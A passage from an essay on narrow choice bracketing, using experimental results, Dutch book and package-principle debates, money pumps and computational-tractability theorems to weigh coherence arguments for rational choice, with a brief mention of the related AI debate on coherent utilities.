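In the second experiment, the researchers tried to arbitrage their participants directly, and the results depended heavily on the source of the price difference. When it came from varying amounts of money, they classified 50.3% of participants as narrow bracketers and 14.6% as broad. When it came from violations of expected utility theory, they classified 13.6% as narrow and 46.3% as broad. When it came from violations of the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out choosing x over y from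 one menu and y over x from another if both options are on both menus, they classified 26.3% as narrow and 38.1% as broad.

These reversals make it hard to treat 74% or 89% as the share of narrow bracketers in a population. They also limit what the theorems about narrow bracketers can predict, since people seem to decide separately much more often in some kinds of problems than in others.

### Who brackets narrowly

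Rabin and Weizsäcker conclude that numerical complexity doesn't determine whether people combine their choices. If people chose A with D because the sums were too hard, those who are good at mathematics should do so less often. In the American survey, respondents who solved three mathematical problems had a 9% lower rate of dominated choices, and those who had taken a college mathematics course had an 8% higher rate, but neither difference was statistically significant. The estimated share of broad bracketers didn't differ significantly with mathematical skill either.

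In Aarhus, too, mathematics grades had almost no correlation with choosing A with D. Students who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, a set of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, chose A with D less often, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). One puzzle states that a bat and a ball cost 110 kroner together and that the bat costs 100 kroner more than the ball, and asks for the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 kroner, but the correct one is 5. Koch and Nafziger suggest that narrow bracketers tend to answer on impulse and accept a problem as it is presented. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's first explanation, that people don't think of adding, better than their later emphasis on difficulty.

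More loss-averse students were also more likely to choose A with D, so this choice reflects tastes as well as bracketing. This is clearer in the American survey, where Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 21% of men and no women bracketed broadly. Men still made dominated choices about as often as women, because they were more willing to gamble on losses.

Narrow framing may not be a single trait. Students who chose A with D were also more likely to ignore money they received at the start of another task. But they were no more likely to have insured a phone or a bicycle, to keep separate budgets for different kinds of spending, or to set daily study goals. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about self-control tended to favour budgets and daily goals, which Koch and Nafziger regard as deliberate ways of resisting temptation.

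### Repeated gambles and displayed totals

People also face similar risks one after another. In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) offered a gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. More people were willing to play it five times than once, as Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz (2021) recount in *Choice bracketing and experience-based choice*. A single play loses money half the time, but five plays together lose money only if all five go wrong, a chance of about 3%.

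In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) found a similar effect without changing the number of gambles. Participants invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw the returns one period at a time than when they had to commit for three periods in advance. The usual explanation is myopic loss aversion, which means that people dislike losses and see more of them when they check often. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) note that many studies support this account, but that recent evidence suggests it may apply only in highly artificial settings.

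Taking more risk in these experiments isn't necessarily an improvement. The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a single bet but offered to take 100 of them. Under expected utility theory, someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth should also refuse the 100 bets. Even if the colleague's answers were inconsistent, either one could have been the mistake.

The case for displaying totals is much stronger for dominated choices. The display nearly eliminated them in London and in two of the survey problems, and many remained only in Example 2. Telling people to look at everything has less effect. When Ellis and Freeman urged participants in online follow-ups to examine both parts of a decision, more did so, but few additional participants bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had already seen enough to combine the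 parts but did not.

Somebody has to prepare the display, however, and know which decisions belong in it. Two decisions with two options each have four combinations, but ten such decisions have 1,024. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman (2011) recommends a less laborious "risk policy", a standing rule for a class of choices, such as always taking the highest deductible on insurance or never buying an extended warranty. He limits the advice to independent risks that are small relative to one's wealth, and excludes long shots.

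None of the experiments above tested such a policy, but a person who always took the option with the higher expected value would avoid choosing A with D in all four of Rabin and Weizsäcker's problems, without adding up outcomes across decisions. The rule would be less useful when one risk offsets another. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, point out that narrow bracketers overlook the risks they already carry and so neglect chances to hedge. Someone following the expected-value rule would have no reason to look for those chances either.

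## What the problem shows about coherence arguments

A coherence argument tries to show that rational agents must satisfy some axiom because anyone who violates it would choose something worse by their own standards. The best-known kind uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens. The students who chose A with D were in a similar position, since each choice looked acceptable and the combination did not. But their mistake came from failing to combine the choices, and they could correct it without satisfying all the axioms that coherence arguments are meant to support.

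### The Dutch book and the package principle

The standard coherence argument about degrees of belief assumes that a person's confidence in a proposition fixes the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it. Someone 30% confident of rain, for example, would pay or accept $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Suppose a football fan is 30% confident that one team will win a tournament, 30% confident that a second team will, and only 50% confident that one or the other will. The laws of probability require the last figure to be 60%.

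A bookmaker sells the fan a $100 ticket on each team for $30 apiece, and buys a $100 ticket on "either team" from the fan for $50. The fan has paid $60 and received $50, and loses the $10 difference whatever happens. If either team wins, the fan collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on another, and if neither wins, no ticket pays.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that whenever someone's betting prices violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. The argument also needs the converse, that prices that obey the axioms can't produce a sure loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this in 1955 for a restricted class of bets. If prices that obey the axioms could also produce a sure loss, the threat of one would be no reason to obey them.

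Getting from the prices of the single bets to the loss on all three requires a further premise, the package principle. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a version in which someone who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. More loosely, anyone who finds each of several bets acceptable must find all of them together acceptable. The fan might reject this principle, liking each of the three trades but still refusing the set. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* raises the same difficulty, since it is unclear why people who care about the net outcome of all their transactions ought to make all three.

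The philosopher Frederic Schick pressed this objection in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). Armendt illustrates it in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) with a traveller who has $2. The bus home costs $1 and a cab costs $6. The traveller would happily bet $1 to win $6 if a die lands on 6, or make the same bet on a 5, because a loss would still leave the bus fare. Taking both bets would probably mean walking home, so the traveller refuses the pair, which is not obviously irrational.

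Armendt nevertheless defends the argument. A ticket on "either team" pays the same amount in the same circumstances as two tickets, one on each team, so a person who values them differently has given two values to one thing. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency" and regards the sure loss as a dramatic way of exposing it.

That explains why the pair should be worth as much as the "either team" ticket, but not why it should be worth the sum of the two separate prices. Armendt argues that the natural reason for valuing a pair below its parts is a special dislike of compounded losses. Someone with that dislike should also quote different odds for large and small stakes, which the argument's assumptions already rule out. Armendt acknowledges that this defence doesn't cover people who value a package above its parts, such as someone who would overpay for one broad insurance policy.

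Rabinowicz (2014) argues instead, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, that people who can do the logic and the sums, and who want to be better off, can be exploited in this way only if they decide on the offers separately. A fan who considered all three trades together would see that refusing them all is $10 better than accepting them all. On Rabinowicz's view, Dutch books therefore give people a reason to satisfy the probability axioms only if they are going to decide bet by bet.

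Rabinowicz thinks the advice matters less when the offers arrive together, because it would be artificial to ignore the other offers. Deciding on each offer separately in that case seems to him "a purely theoretical construct". The concurrent decisions problem is good evidence that people do decide this way, since most of the 1981 students apparently did so even with both choices on one page.

The results also count against the package principle as a description of what people value. If people who prefer A to B and D to C also preferred A with D to B with C, many of the 1981 respondents who saw the totals should have chosen A with D, but none did. People who make the two choices separately get the package whether or not they would have accepted it.

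### Expected utility in every choice

Expected utility theory rests on axioms about how a person ranks lotteries. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the remaining probability leads to the same result in both cases.

A person can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility in each choice taken separately and still pick A with D. A narrow bracketer with the 1992 value function and unweighted probabilities does this. Such a person ranks every lottery by its average value on a fixed scale, which is all that expected utility requires, so no series of questions about single lotteries would reveal a contradiction.

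Rabin and Weizsäcker say their analysis reinforces Wakker's 2005 observation that satisfying the axioms in each separate choice is not enough for the rationality people associate with expected utility. The axioms constrain how someone ranks lotteries, but they do not specify whether a lottery's outcomes are the payoffs of one decision or the person's total.

A defender of the theory can reply that the outcomes should always be totals. Someone who applies expected utility that way, and prefers more money to less, will never choose A with D. But this result depends on the requirement to add up, which comes from outside the axioms. That requirement also makes the theory a poor description of behaviour. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that, for sums like those in the American survey, standard expected utility over total earnings implies near risk neutrality. In one group that faced Examples 2 and 4,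 only 2% of the choices fitted that prediction.

### Combining choices without expected utility

Someone can also add up every total correctly and still violate independence. Tversky and Kahneman found that 78% of one group preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, while 58% of another group preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the same as the first with each chance of winning cut to a quarter, so independence requires the same preference in both.

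Imagine a person who gives every chance short of certainty four-fifths of its usual weight. To value a lottery, they start from its worst payoff and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight they give to the chance of doing at least that well:

value = worst payoff + the sum of w(chance of reaching the next payoff) × (increase in payoff)

Here w(p) is 0.8p when p is below 1, and w(1) is 1. An 80% chance of $45 is worth 0.64 × 45, or $28.80, so this person takes the sure $30. A 20% chance of $45 is worth $7.20 and a 25% chance of $30 is worth $6, so they now take the longer shot. That violates independence. Applied to the totals in the original problem, the same rule gives these values:

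| Pair | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | certain | −$510 |
| A with D | −760 + 0.2 × 1,000 | −$560 |
| B with C | −750 + 0.2 × 1,000 | −$550 |
| B with D | −1,000 + 0.35 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 | −$600 |

This person chooses A with C, and ranks B with C above A with D by exactly $10. The dominating combination would also rank higher with other numbers. If one lottery dominates another, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount, and any w that rises with p preserves that advantage. A broad bracketer of this kind therefore never picks a dominated combination from a complete list.

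The weights apply to the chance of doing at least as well as a given payoff. This matters because the formula in the 1981 article applies them to each payoff separately, which can rank a worse gamble above a better one. If someone treats 5% as 8% and 10% as 13%, a 5% chance of $100 plus another 5% chance of $99 is worth $15.92 to them, while a 10% chance of $100, which is plainly better, is worth $13. Even this person would prefer B with C to A with D, because the two pairs have the same probabilities and B with C has better payoffs. Rabin and Weizsäcker know of no theory of broad bracketing that allows the opposite preference. Even theories of disappointment that permit other violations of dominance don't allow it, because B with C is A with D plus a sure sum.

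People can therefore avoid the students' mistake by combining the choices and preferring more money to less. They don't need to maximize expected utility, so the independence axiom has to be defended on other grounds.

### Choices made over time

The usual place to look is in sequential choices, such as a two-stage game that Tversky and Kahneman described. The game has a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of leading to a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Before it starts, the person with the four-fifths weights wants to gamble if they reach the choice, because planning to gamble is worth $7.20 to them and planning to take the $30 is worth $6. If they do reach it, however, they will prefer the $30.

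Because they foresee this, they would pay $1 at the outset to have the $30 option removed. They would then hold the same gamble they could have had for nothing by sticking to the plan, so they would end up $1 worse off whatever the outcome of the draws.

A person with these preferences loses the dollar only if they decide afresh at the second stage and can't hold themselves to a plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends what he calls resolute choice, in which a person forms a plan and carries it out, and someone who chose this way would keep the dollar.

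Foresight without resolve may not be enough, as Rabinowicz shows with a money pump, a series of trades that takes money from someone whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose a person owns x, prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, and would pay $1 for each swap. A seller plans three offers. If one refusal ends the dealing, a far-sighted person makes one swap and stops. But if the seller repeats any refused offer until there have been three offers in all, the person knows they will accept the last one whatever they then hold. Reasoning backwards, they accept all three and end up with x again, $3 poorer.

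The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that this shows the person is irrational. At the start they can only predict their later choices, so they do not have the option of refusing all three offers, and no option they do have dominates the one they choose. On this view, the $3 is what their preferences cost them. Rabinowicz replied with a case in which the person could settle the whole sequence in advance but decides step by step anyway. Levi answered that the mistake would then be ignoring available options, whatever the person's preferences.

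Rabinowicz considers that too strict, because almost every decision ignores some options. A more modest rule would require anyone who considers a dominated option to consider at least one that dominates it. People who decide piecemeal satisfy this rule because they never consider the whole package. But so do the students who chose A with D, which makes the rule look too lenient, since they could have found the better pair by simple addition. Levi's diagnosis fits the students better, but it is less convincing for choices made years apart, which a person may have no way to settle together.

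The same issue arises in a debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent that doesn't waste resources by its own standards will behave as if it had consistent utilities. One of his examples is a hospital budget. If the hospital pays much more to save a life in one decision than it is willing to pay in another, moving money between them could save more lives for the same total. The example depends on adding up lives and money across decisions. Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such strategies by refusing to choose anything it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. This rule links each choice to previous ones without requiring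 the agent to maximise expected utility. The narrow bracketer who picks A with D, by contrast, has consistent utilities in each decision but wastes money across them.

### Which preference to give up

Tversky and Kahneman themselves had doubts about coherence as a standard. They said that modern theorists of rational choice made coherent preferences their sole criterion to avoid the difficult problem of justifying values. The criterion requires people to resolve inconsistencies but gives no guidance on how. It assumes that someone who carefully asks what they really want will arrive at coherent preferences, which is doubtful if the answer changes with how the choice is presented.

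Even in the concurrent decisions problem, where the totals are plainly the better guide, coherence excludes only A with D and leaves the choice among the remaining pairs to taste. A person who regrets A with D can repair the mistake by giving up A, D or both. The Londoners who saw the totals all avoided A with D, but they divided among the other three pairs.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested supplementing coherence with a predictive question, "What will I feel then?" The answer might sometimes be a reason to use narrow accounts, since they also noted that a frame can change how an outcome feels. Someone who will feel a loss keenly, whatever they gain elsewhere, has a reason to consider that loss.

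### Gains and losses as news

Kőszegi and Rabin developed a related idea into a formal model, which Rabin and Weizsäcker discuss as a possible defence of narrow bracketing. In this model, people feel pleasure or displeasure at news about their future consumption, so a small loss can hurt at once even if it barely affects what they eventually consume. When risks resolve at different times, each brings its own news, and it can be rational to treat them separately.

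Rabin and Weizsäcker reply that this can't excuse choices like A with D in their experiments, because the lotteries resolve together and participants get only one piece of news, about the total.

A stronger reply is that the two pairs carry the same risk. Each turns out either $750 better or $250 worse than its own expected value, with the same chances, and B with C is $10 better in both the good and the bad outcome. Separating the two draws in time wouldn't make A with D more attractive unless the person cared when the news arrived or which gamble it came from. The defence is more plausible for choices that aren't dominated, such as refusing two favourable bets that resolve weeks apart.

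### When combining takes too long

Another defence appeals to limited time. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) models a person who faces many decisions at once and receives income x₁ from the first, x₂ from the second, and so on. Choices are rational in this model if they maximise the expected value of some utility function over the whole list of incomes. They are tractable if an algorithm could make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description, and symmetric if the person doesn't care which decision produces which income.

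Camara proves that choices with all three properties are indistinguishable from narrow bracketing, assuming that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it. Under that assumption, the utility function must have the form

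u = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as decisions multiply, so it doesn't vindicate the students, who had only four pairs to compare, few enough for anyone. Another problem is that if f is curved, a dollar from one decision is not interchangeable with a dollar from another, and a person can maximise this utility while choosing A with D. They count as rational in the model only because its definition doesn't require them to prefer more money in total. Camara points out that for an investor who cares about total income alone, the formula implies risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person takes B and is indifferent between C and D, so they never end up with A and D.

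Without symmetry, and under a stronger assumption about computation, Camara's theorems allow some links between decisions. For example, a consumer can work out what to buy for each place they might live, treating sunscreen and winter coats separately, and then choose where to live. But the number of such links must stay limited, or finding the best plan becomes intractable.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara then asks what people should do when their goal doesn't have a tractable form. For many such goals, again under an assumption stronger than P differing from NP, no method of choosing can at once be tractable, agree with expected utility for some utility function, and guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable payoff. Someone with unlimited computing power could give up tractability. Someone with limited time can keep expected utility by bracketing, but loses the guarantee. They can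 instead use an approximation algorithm. The one Camara discusses secures at least half of the best payoff, but no utility function can rationalise its choices.

This result reverses the usual coherence argument, since a person can do better by their own lights by violating the axioms. But it relies on the standard definition of rationality, which is strict because it requires the best choice every time. Camara points out that a method that finds the best option 99% of the time and a worse one otherwise would fail this definition. Camara concludes that economists need other definitions, and one that tolerated rare mistakes might avoid the conflict.
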